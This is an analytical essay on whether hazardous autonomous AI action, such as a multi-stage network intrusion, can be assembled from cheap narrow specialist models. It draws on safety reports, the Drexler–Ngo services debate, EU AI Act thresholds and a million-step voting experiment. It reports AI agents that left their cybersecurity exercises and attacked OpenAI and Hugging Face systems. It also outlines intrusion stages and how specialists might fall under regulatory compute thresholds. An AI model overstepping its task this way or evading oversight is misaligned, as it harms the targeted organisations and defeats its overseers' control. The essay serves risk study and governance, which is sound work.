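# Whether dangerous autonomous AI action can be assembled from narrow specialist models

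## What it means to break dangerous autonomy into skills

Hazardous autonomous action is a sequence of harmful steps that an AI system carries out with little or no human direction, such as breaking into a computer network or copying itself to new machines. Some researchers think this takes a broadly capable model that understands its situation, plans, and copes when things go wrong, while others think a set of cheap, narrow models would be enough if each handled a single kind of step. The answer affects where to look for the danger, because much of today's safety testing concentrates on the most capable models.

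### An intrusion from first access to stolen data

Cyberattacks tend to go through the same stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes a typical attacker who identifies targets and weaknesses, develops and uses a means of attack, and then keeps access long enough to steal data or destroy systems.

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a firm that makes dental equipment. The attacker finds out which of the firm's machines face the internet and what software they run. One of the machines has a known flaw, which the attacker exploits to take control of it (first access). The attacker then searches that machine for stored passwords and uses one to reach a second machine inside the network. The attacker sets up another entry point in case someone closes the first, then finds the server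 that holds the customer records and copies them out.

An agent could take the attacker's place. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that let it act and see the results. The model produces a command, software executes it and returns the output to the model as text, and the model produces the next command. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and order of work that the model needs to carry out an intrusion rather than only describe one.

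The model in the loop may be a general-purpose model, trained for a wide range of tasks, or a specialist model, trained mainly for one kind of task. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Many of them run only on their developers' servers, so the developers can suspend customers who misuse them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it on their own hardware and modify it, so its developer can't cut off users in this way.

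Developers make specialists by modifying existing models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring is cheap when a program can do it. Bengio and colleagues give mathematics and code as the standard examples. Hacking exercises can be scored this way too, because a program can check whether the model retrieved a file planted on a practice machine. An attacker could therefore train a free open-weight model on one skill without paying people to grade the results.

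The cost of training a specialist depends on the method. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning a small model (further training on selected examples) takes a few hours on a graphics processor, and that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing than this fine-tuning because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from. Distillation, another inexpensive method, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher"; Bengio and colleagues report cases that needed only 1,000 examples. A specialist trained this way still gets its skill from a more capable model, even if that model takes no part in the intrusion.

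### Two views and three claims

On the generalist view, the hard part of an intrusion is handling what the attacker did not expect, because real networks are untidy and defenders react. A system working alone has to notice that its understanding of the situation is wrong, work out why, and make a new plan. Training it on more separate skills does not solve this, because developers cannot train a separate skill for a situation they did not foresee. On this view, dangerous autonomy therefore arrives with broadly capable models.

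In the specialist view, most attacks consist of familiar steps, and a developer can train a small model for each step, test it and improve it. Ordinary software can then call the models in order. Surprises matter less than they seem to, because an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can try again or choose another target. Dangerous autonomy could therefore be possible without a frontier model, at a price many people can afford.

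Both views concern decomposition, which means splitting a task into steps that separate workers can do. Arguments for it often run together three claims:

1. The listing claim: someone can write the task down as a series of steps.
2. The narrowness claim: each step needs only a narrow skill.
3. The joining claim: it takes nothing general to join the steps.

The dental firm's case easily fits the listing claim and may well fit the narrowness claim, but the intrusion in that story worked. Suppose instead that the attacker reaches the server that should hold the customer records and finds it empty, because the firm moved them to an outside supplier last month. The specialist for searching databases correctly returns nothing, and the specialist for passwords has found a valid password to the wrong machine. The intrusion has stopped even though every component worked. Continuing requires a guess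 about where the records went, perhaps based on an invoice that no step in the plan called for opening.

Once somebody has made that guess, the detour is just a few more steps, each as narrow as the others. The listing and narrowness claims are true of this intrusion, but the joining claim is false. Any successful attack will look decomposable afterwards, so a list of its steps is poor evidence that no general ability went into it. Runs in which the list was incomplete at the start provide better evidence.

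A defender of the specialist view can answer that an attacker who will take anyone's records should give up on this firm and move to the next. This does not help an attacker who wants this firm's records, and it works less well as tasks get longer, because small error rates add up over many steps.

An experiment with a harmless task shows that models able to do a task alone can do worse at it together. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 language models small mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each model first worked alone, with the full map and then with two partial maps that together made up the whole. Then two copies of the same model got one partial map each and had to agree on every move in conversation. Only about a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with one full map. Almost all did worse in pairs, although each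 pair had the same information in total. In one conversation, a copy of xAI's Grok-3 gave positions with the row first, and its partner read them with the column first. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings agree, so the mismatch did not show at once.

A single opening message from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, considerably improved the results of two weaker models, largely by establishing a system of coordinates. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini throughout, the pair averaged 0.77 (a perfect route scores 1) if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. Bringing in o3 later helped less the longer the weaker models had already been exchanging messages.

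Both camps can cite this result. It shows that joining is a separate ability, which a model may lack even when it can do the whole task alone. But a programmer who foresaw the confusion could have prevented it with one line of instructions, and Davidson and colleagues deliberately left out any fixed format. The models also date from 2025, and none was a trained specialist. Davidson and colleagues expect specialisation to make joining harder, because a more specialised agent more often meets problems outside its expertise. This is plausible, but their maze experiments did not test it.

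### Four jobs, and who could do them

The joining claim is easier to test if we break joining into the four jobs that a long task involves: splitting the task, carrying out each step, keeping track of what is known and done, and recovering when something unforeseen goes wrong. At the dental firm, splitting the task means deciding to search for passwords before searching for records. One of the steps is exploiting the flaw in the first machine. Keeping track means remembering which password opens which machine. Recovery becomes necessary when the server turns out to be empty.

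A different worker could hold each job:

| Job | A person | Ordinary code | A specialist model | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Plans the intrusion in advance | Follows a checklist that someone wrote earlier | Proposes the next step, after training on many attack plans | Writes a plan for this firm and revises it |
| Carrying out a step | Works at the keyboard | Runs a ready-made program against a known flaw | Exploits flaws of the kind it trained on | Does the same work, often at a higher price |
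| Keeping track | Takes notes | Stores machines, passwords and finished steps in a database | Condenses long outputs into short entries | Compares entries and finds contradictions |
| Recovering | Finds the cause and changes the plan | Retries, or takes a branch that a programmer foresaw | Handles failures that resemble its training | Looks for a cause that nobody listed |

The role of ordinary code in such a scheme is easy to underrate. Belcak and colleagues distinguish agents in which a language model directs the work from agents in which a controller program does. They argue that every model in the second kind could be a small specialist. But someone has to write the controller, and, like a good checklist, it contains general understanding that its author worked out in advance. The resulting system may run without human direction, and be dangerous for that reason, but only in situations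 its author foresaw.

Even advocates of small models tend to leave recovery to large ones. Belcak and colleagues would still use a large model, but sparingly, where general reasoning is essential. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, also makes small models the default and falls back on large ones for the hardest cases. Both works are about lawful business software, whose owners cannot ignore a failed task the way a thief can.

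In February 2026, people still did the first and last jobs in the table. Bengio and colleagues wrote that people usually split operations into manageable subtasks and stepped in when errors occurred, while AI systems automated technical subtasks. Left alone, the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. But between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body.

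### Small models and narrow models

Much of the evidence for the specialist view comes from small models, but small models are not always specialists. Belcak and colleagues define a small language model by hardware alone, as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Among their examples, Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 small is a general-purpose model that does well at language understanding, commonsense reasoning and writing code. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, of nearly the same size, stands out for one skill, calling software tools. Specialists also don't have to be small. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, is one of the systems that Bengio and colleagues describe as specialised for mathematics.

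When a small general-purpose model completes part of an attack, the result shows that a huge model is not necessary for that part, but not that a narrow one would be enough, because the small model may have used its broader abilities to get past unexpected problems. The result is still indirect evidence for the specialist view, since a small specialist is more likely to manage a task that a small generalist can do than one that no small model can do. But training a model for one skill can also weaken others, possibly including those it needs to recover when something goes wrong.

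Specialist models vary in how narrow they are. A language model retrained for hacking can still read English and write ordinary code, and it may use both abilities when a step fails. A cleaner test would compare the same small model before and after its specialist training, in the same harness and on a task that contains surprises.

### The capabilities behind loss of control

Loss of control means more than an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A thief who can switch off the agent he launched has not lost control of it, even if it harms the dental firm. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the United Nations panel, named three conditions for loss of control in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together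 in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Breaking dangerous autonomy into skills bears mainly on capability.

The 2026 safety report lists seven relevant capabilities but says the list is not exhaustive. It also says experts disagree about which combination or level would be required, so none of the seven is known to be necessary. The report does not classify them as narrow or general, so the classifications in the right-hand column below are inferred from its definitions.

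| Capability | What it covers | Narrow or general? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, planning, delegating, using many tools and reaching goals in spite of obstacles | General |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Mixed: a stock lie is narrow, but keeping up a story under questioning is general |
| Theory of mind | Inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | General |
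| Situational awareness | Accessing and using information about itself, how people can modify it, and its surroundings | Mixed: recognising a test may be narrow, but using that knowledge well is general |
| Oversight evasion | Circumventing or disabling monitoring | Narrow against a familiar monitor, general against an unfamiliar one |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act or to believe something | Narrow for one kind of message, general in open conversation |
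| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances | Mixed: copying is narrow, adapting is general |

The tally depends on which list is used. The table in the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also included offensive cyber capabilities and AI development, and hacking is among the easiest skills to train and score separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of eight properties and includes generality in one of them, "agency", along with autonomy and goal complexity. It grades the evidence from 19 studies for each property separately and does not model how the properties combine.

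A component test examines one skill or step, while an end-to-end test requires the system to complete the whole task. Some end-to-end tests in cybersecurity use a cyber range, a simulated network built for multi-step attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats recent results on replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. In cybersecurity, most of the evaluations that Bengio and colleagues surveyed also tested isolated skills rather than a full attack.

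## The argument over narrow services and general agents

One well-known version of the specialist view began as a proposal for making advanced AI safer. In the 2010s, many safety researchers worried about a single artificial agent that would pursue open-ended goals and improve itself until nobody could stop it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that developers didn't need to build such an agent, because narrow systems working together could do all the same useful work. If he is right, narrow systems working together may also be able to do the same harmful work.

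### Bounded services

A service, as Drexler uses the word, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, in which the system receives a text, produces a text in another language and stops. Translating well may require extensive knowledge of chemistry and history. But training that rewards both quality and efficiency penalises computation that does not improve the translation, so broad knowledge need not lead the system to do anything other than translate.

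Developers would add services until the collection could do whatever a general agent could, a result Drexler called "comprehensive AI services". The collection could include agents, as long as their tasks had limits. It would also include services that develop new services, so it could grow to meet a demand that no existing service covered.

He had several reasons for expecting AI to go this way. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, and none of them has to master the others' fields, because little of what a chemist knows depends on what an accountant knows. People can learn these subjects in parallel, and so can machines. Developers can test a component on its own, reuse it in other products and limit the information it receives, all of which is harder with one opaque system. And if services could do all the useful work, companies and armies would have little practical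 reason to take the greater risk of building a self-modifying agent.

Drexler also pointed to a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of thousands of small networks. These "experts" developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the managing component and the experts were trained together as parts of one network. An attacker who downloads five separately trained specialists does not get a component trained to manage them.

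To match tasks with services, he imagined a high-dimensional space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Software would place a new task in this space and call the nearest service. If no service covered the task, a service that develops other services would fill the gap, which would take longer and require a fuller description of the task. The problem of the dental firm's empty server falls in such a gap. Training a specialist for the missing step might be cheap, but something would first have to work out what that step is. The scheme moves this general ability into the service that develops other services.

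Drexler would probably accept this, since he treats a general capacity to develop services as equivalent to general intelligence. But he thought a general *agent* was unnecessary. He also warned that services could help bad actors, that people could use them to build dangerous agents, and that services linked together might begin to behave like an agent nobody had designed.

### Strong services, weak services

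Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly all of them better than any human. He objected that if the services are powerful, it is hard to make sure each one is safe, and if they are weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

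Translation is a favourable case for Drexler's safety argument because each job is short and has an obvious end. Ngo accepted that developers could limit many services to such jobs, but he doubted that they could do so with an overseer, the service that assigns work to all the others. An overseer needs wide knowledge and skill at planning, and it has to follow plans through to the end, however long they take. If it acquired a goal of its own, it could use every other service to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, and a defender of the proposal gave that answer in the online discussion. The safety of the whole system would then depend on whether such an overseer could perform as well as one that isn't made of separate services.

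Another exchange in that discussion concerned deadlines. A service that only maximised its score would seize more computers if they helped it do its task better. The defender hoped that a short enough time limit would leave no time to acquire and use extra resources. This is plausible for translating a sentence, but much less so for an intrusion that runs for days. Giving a system a bounded task also does not guarantee that it will stay within that task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their cybersecurity exercises to attack Hugging Face. However, those agents ran on general-purpose models, and Drexler wanted to limit a system's training and resources as well as its instructions.

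Ngo used the essay he was writing to question whether weak services could be combined to do complex work. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service would handle the understanding while another did the writing. He also thought people were bad at designing such divisions, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming systems whose parts researchers had specified. It would also be wasteful to build the same faculties separately for each service that needs them.

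Developments since 2019 support this last point. A single general-purpose language model can now translate, summarise and write code. Specialist systems have multiplied, as Drexler expected, but many are built on general-purpose models.

Research on teams of agents also supports Ngo. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, cite a 2025 study in which systems of several language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because the agents pursued conflicting goals, lost context when handing over work or did not check results properly. In another study they cite, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order. But these agents had to coordinate by exchanging messages, which a fixed program that calls each specialist in turn would avoid.

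The dilemma is also less of an obstacle for an attacker than for a company. An attacker doesn't need services that are safe for other people to use, and he only has to get past the defences of the firm he picks, rather than compete with unified agents. An assembly of specialists too unreliable for any serious business could still rob a dental supplier that neglects its software updates.

One participant in the 2019 discussion concluded that dangerous services are likely to arrive first, because many services that increase risk can be narrow technical problem-solvers, while many that reduce it seem to need general reasoning. A later commenter supported the generalist view, arguing that in a conflict a unified agent can react faster than a collection of services that must pass information to one another. This speed matters when a defender is closing entry points during an attack.

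The debate also covered how long people would stay in charge. Ngo expected competition to push them out, since a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI system's advice only slows the company down. The defender answered that checking a plan takes little time, much as a driver follows a navigation app but watches for closed roads. Ngo thought a person in this role would be more like a board of directors with the power to stop the system. By the definition used here, a system that works this way is already close to autonomous, whether it consists of one model or many.

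### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is most acute when a system combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it performs a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it performs like a human expert at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence.

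Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, would make the rules stricter with each property a system has. At the upper tiers, a developer would need a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the system is safe enough. The table applies his tiers to three attack tools, using classifications inferred from his definitions.

| System | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
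|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist that finds software flaws at expert level when someone asks | Intelligence | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| The same specialist in a harness that acts on its findings unattended | Intelligence and autonomy | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Several specialists that together handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks unattended | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, plus a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove |

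Developers of narrow systems could also avoid the strictest part of Aguirre's liability scheme, which would make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove them at fault. Developers could claim the same exemption for systems that are weak, passive, small in computing terms or demonstrably safe. Yet Aguirre adds in a note that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The same reasoning could apply to hacking, which he does not discuss there. With such exceptions, the regulator has to consider what a narrow system is for as well as how many of the three properties it has.

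Aguirre favours joining narrow systems and cites Drexler's model for doing so. No component would approach general intelligence. The composite would be general and capable, but people would monitor its parts and make the important decisions. This arrangement keeps the composite safe only while its owner wants human control, and a thief who wants his agents to work while he sleeps would remove that control.

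Aguirre's method of counting compute adds up the computation behind every network that contributed to an output, including the teacher of any distilled model. But a set of small specialists would still fall far below his limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Five such models take about 3 × 10²⁴, a three-hundredth of his proposed cap of 10²⁷. The small-compute exemption would apply up to a tenth of the cap at most, and the five models would use about a thirtieth of that. A set of specialists could thus belong in the strictest row of the table because of its abilities and still qualify for an exemption because of its size, unless the specialists were distilled from a very large teacher.

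### A patchwork that nobody planned

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a network that, unlike Aguirre's composite, becomes generally capable without a designer. These Google DeepMind researchers use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass work to one another, none of which is an AGI on its own.

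In one example, four agents produce a financial report. The first plans the work and asks the second to find market news and company filings. The third extracts the figures from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

For a network of narrow agents to become generally capable, the agents need complementary skills, which can come from different training, tools or harnesses. They also need shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, to find each other's skills and exchange work. Finally, connecting and using agents has to be cheap, or the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later or not at all. The network could even hire people for narrow jobs, as long as it set the goals.

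Tomašev and colleagues think the change could come suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program or agent that distributes tasks. The new ability would come entirely from better coordination, with every specialist unchanged. It might go unnoticed at first, because standard evaluations test one system at a time. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve many kinds of problems that no member can solve alone.

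The hypothesis describes a possible future, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. It also supports the specialist view less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because an agent can fall short of AGI and still be very broad, as today's general-purpose models are. In the financial example, the agent that plans the work and writes the summary does most of the coordination, and nothing in the example requires it to be narrow. Part of the original motivation has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best single models have since passed that limit.

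### Coordination as a separate ability

If so much depends on joining, it would help to measure it apart from skill at the steps. Imas and colleagues do this in an economic model of firms whose workers may be people or AI systems. Each worker has some task skills and a separate score for coordination. In their introductory example, the output per member of a team is

L × exp(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

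where m is the number of members, L is the team's combined skill and c is its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small team and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of coordinating. It gets worse as the team grows, unless c is 1 or more.

In this example, each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and each writer has the opposite scores. The product needs both skills, so L is the harmonic mean of the team's two average scores, which is low if either average is low. For six coders, L is 1.8 and each member produces 5.0 units. For three coders and three writers, both averages are 5, so L is 5 and each member produces 13.8 units. The mixed team produces almost three times as much per member, although its members are no more skilled individually.

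The best team size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the coordination score. These specialists all score 0.75, so their best team size is six. At a score of 0.90 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.95 it is 34. At scores of 1 or more there is no best size, because a larger team always produces more per member. The formula does not include L, so doubling everyone's skill doubles the output but leaves the best size at six.

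A coordinator who scores 0.97 for coordination but only 1 for both coding and writing would rank last on a test of coding and writing. This worker would produce 2.3 units alone, but in a balanced team of six raises total output from 82.7 to 91.0, a gain of 8.3.

This suggests that, in an intrusion, a model that is weak at exploiting flaws could still be the most useful addition to a set of specialists. That favours the specialist view, since the model that joins the steps need not be good at the steps themselves. But Imas and colleagues describe coordination as communicating well, understanding norms and sharing aims, which sounds more like a bundle of general abilities than a narrow skill. Coordination is a score in their model, which leaves open whether narrow training could produce it. They also call the formula a little "ad hoc" and present its results as scenarios, not forecasts. The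 formula includes a cost of coordinating, but it doesn't cover recovery from failure because no step in it fails.

They expect AI systems to have some advantages here. Copies of one model share the same internal representations and can hand over their complete working state, whereas a person has to summarise. A set of different specialists would lose part of this advantage, because each model has learned its own representations, but it would gain complementary skills that identical copies lack. So far even copies have trouble working together. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in September 2026 that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour.

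### What the law counts

Lawmakers who expect danger from general agents will write rules for large general models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this in its chapter on general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Act places stricter duties on those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added a rough test of generality, which a model passes if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines exclude models that pass this test but do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

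A small model specialized in hacking can fall outside these criteria. If a developer trained it from scratch and it could do little except hack, it would not be a general-purpose model, so the systemic-risk rules would not apply, however dangerous it was. The Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the stricter group, but only if that model is general-purpose.

A specialist is more likely to be made from an existing open-weight model. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would probably count as general-purpose, but that is only about a sixteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 2 × 10²³ operations. Ten hours of fine-tuning on one Nvidia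 H100 processor uses at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, several thousand times less. Joining five such specialists doesn't change this, because the threshold applies to each model's training separately.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a broader case against relying on rules of this kind. They argue that developers and regulators try to find a model's dangerous abilities before release, while a growing share of ability comes from what people do with the model afterwards. People can achieve these "non-model gains" by letting the model compute for longer on each problem, building a better system around it with tools and further training, or giving it access to restricted assets such as undisclosed software flaws.

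Some of their examples involve small models. A model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by using a method that combines many of its own attempts at an answer. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Designing such a system is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and anyone can copy a published design.

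The argument doesn't settle the question in favour of the specialist view, because Goemans and colleagues also write that complicated systems can gain more from a highly capable model than from a weak one. If so, the harness multiplies the model's ability rather than replacing it, and tests of frontier models remain important. They want to keep those tests and add rules for the systems built on models, the organisations that supply them, interactions between agents, and cloud computing. Rules for cloud providers would reach an attacker who rents computing power, but not one who runs small specialist models on a machine at home. Their last proposal is to make society more resilient, which for the dental firm would mean fixing the known flaw before anyone uses it.

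## A puzzle of a million steps solved by a small model

Long tasks often go wrong because a single step fails. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and mistakes can't be repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A worker who gets 99.9% of steps right will finish ten steps without a mistake 99% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, the worker would need to average no more than one mistake in about 1.4 million steps.

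Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent's risk of failure is the same in every minute of that time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80% of 20-minute tasks. Ord later concluded instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls during a task.

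Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, as Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If some tasks are riskier than others, the combined results look as if the risk falls over time, even when it stays constant within every task. Zhao also had two reasoning models do the same first steps in a shorter task and in one twice as long. Both did worse on those steps in the longer task, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. This is a reason to split up long tasks, because a model that sees only what it needs for one step has less to confuse it.

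Mistakes also come in clusters. In the long agent runs behind *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves a larger share of runs with no mistakes than pⁿ, the share expected if mistakes were independent. Clustering therefore raises the success rate on tasks that a single mistake ruins, although *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats pⁿ as an upper bound because of it.

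### One move per call

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. In 2025, Apple researchers asked leading reasoning models for whole solutions. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models did well on small puzzles and failed completely beyond about eight disks.

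*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that this came from small random errors adding up, rather than from a failure of reasoning, which is how some people interpreted it. Models received an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk version of the puzzle, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves as one would expect from such errors.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to a language model for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy:

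- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

In each call, the model gave one move and the resulting position. A program extracted both and put them in the next prompt. No prompt included the rest of the game, and the model had no tools.

To choose a model, the researchers measured how often various models got a single move wrong. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and adding disks did not raise the error rate. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors among the proprietary models, but GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model in the maze experiments, was projected to complete the puzzle for thousands of dollars less. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers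 used GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model.

The researchers requested at least three answers for every move, over 3.1 million in total, and kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. They discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, because the model had often become confused when this happened. In some discarded answers, the model miscounted the legal moves and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

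### What voting buys

Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. In the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, the right answer wins by three votes. Swapping every vote makes the wrong answer win by three. Any winning sequence has three more votes for the winner than for the loser, so the swapped sequence is always (0.9/0.1)³ = 729 times less likely than the original. The wrong answer therefore wins once in 730 contests, or about 0.14% of the time.

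For an accuracy of p and a required lead of k, the general formula is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 90% accuracy, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about nine times rarer:

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Wrong answer wins | Chance of 1,000 steps without error | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
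| 3 | 3.7 | 0.14% | 25% | Almost zero |
| 5 | 6.2 | 0.0017% | 98% | Almost zero |
| 8 | 10 | 0.0000023% | Over 99.99% | 98% |

A lead of three votes was enough for GPT-4.1 mini because only about one in 1,000 of its shorter answers was wrong. For a task nine times as long, the required lead would grow by about one vote at 90% accuracy, and by less at GPT-4.1 mini's higher accuracy. This slow growth is why Meyerson and colleagues could claim that their method would scale far beyond a million steps.

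Voting was practical because each call made only one move. Two 100-move answers would agree only if all 100 moves matched, and the computation needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### Errors that every copy makes

Under the formula, requiring a larger lead makes the vote less accurate when p is below one half. If a model gets some step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer 23% of the time. With a lead of ten, this falls below 2%.

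Even at steps the model usually gets right, copies that tend to err together count as fewer independent votes than the number cast. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts at competition mathematics count as 2.6. Giving the voters different reasoning strategies so that they would make different mistakes didn't work in that study. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if some situations make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote fails in those situations however many copies take part.

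Using different models helps only up to a point. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each problem to a suitable model, would fail on those 17 too.

Meyerson and colleagues found shared errors even in their uniform puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and it fell when they discarded such answers. Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. In some answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. It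 wrote the resulting position in two different ways across these answers, which helped the system by splitting the wrong votes between two candidates.

### Who solved the puzzle?

GPT-4.1 mini did one of the four jobs in a long task and half of another. It carried out each step and wrote down the new position, which a program then passed on. Meyerson and colleagues split the task and supplied the strategy. They acknowledge this, separating "insight", which produces plans, from "execution", which follows them, and they set out to test execution. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

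The puzzle also contained no surprises, so the model had only its own mistakes to recover from. Every prompt showed the whole position, nothing changed between moves, and each position had exactly one correct next move. A short conventional program could have solved it. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to see how far a language model's reliability could scale.

The strategy is the one language models most often propose for this puzzle when nobody gives them one. In a small follow-up experiment, the model also had to split the problem into steps. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into simpler parts, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that a small model can sometimes find the steps itself,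 although long multiplication, like the puzzle, has a well-known division into steps.

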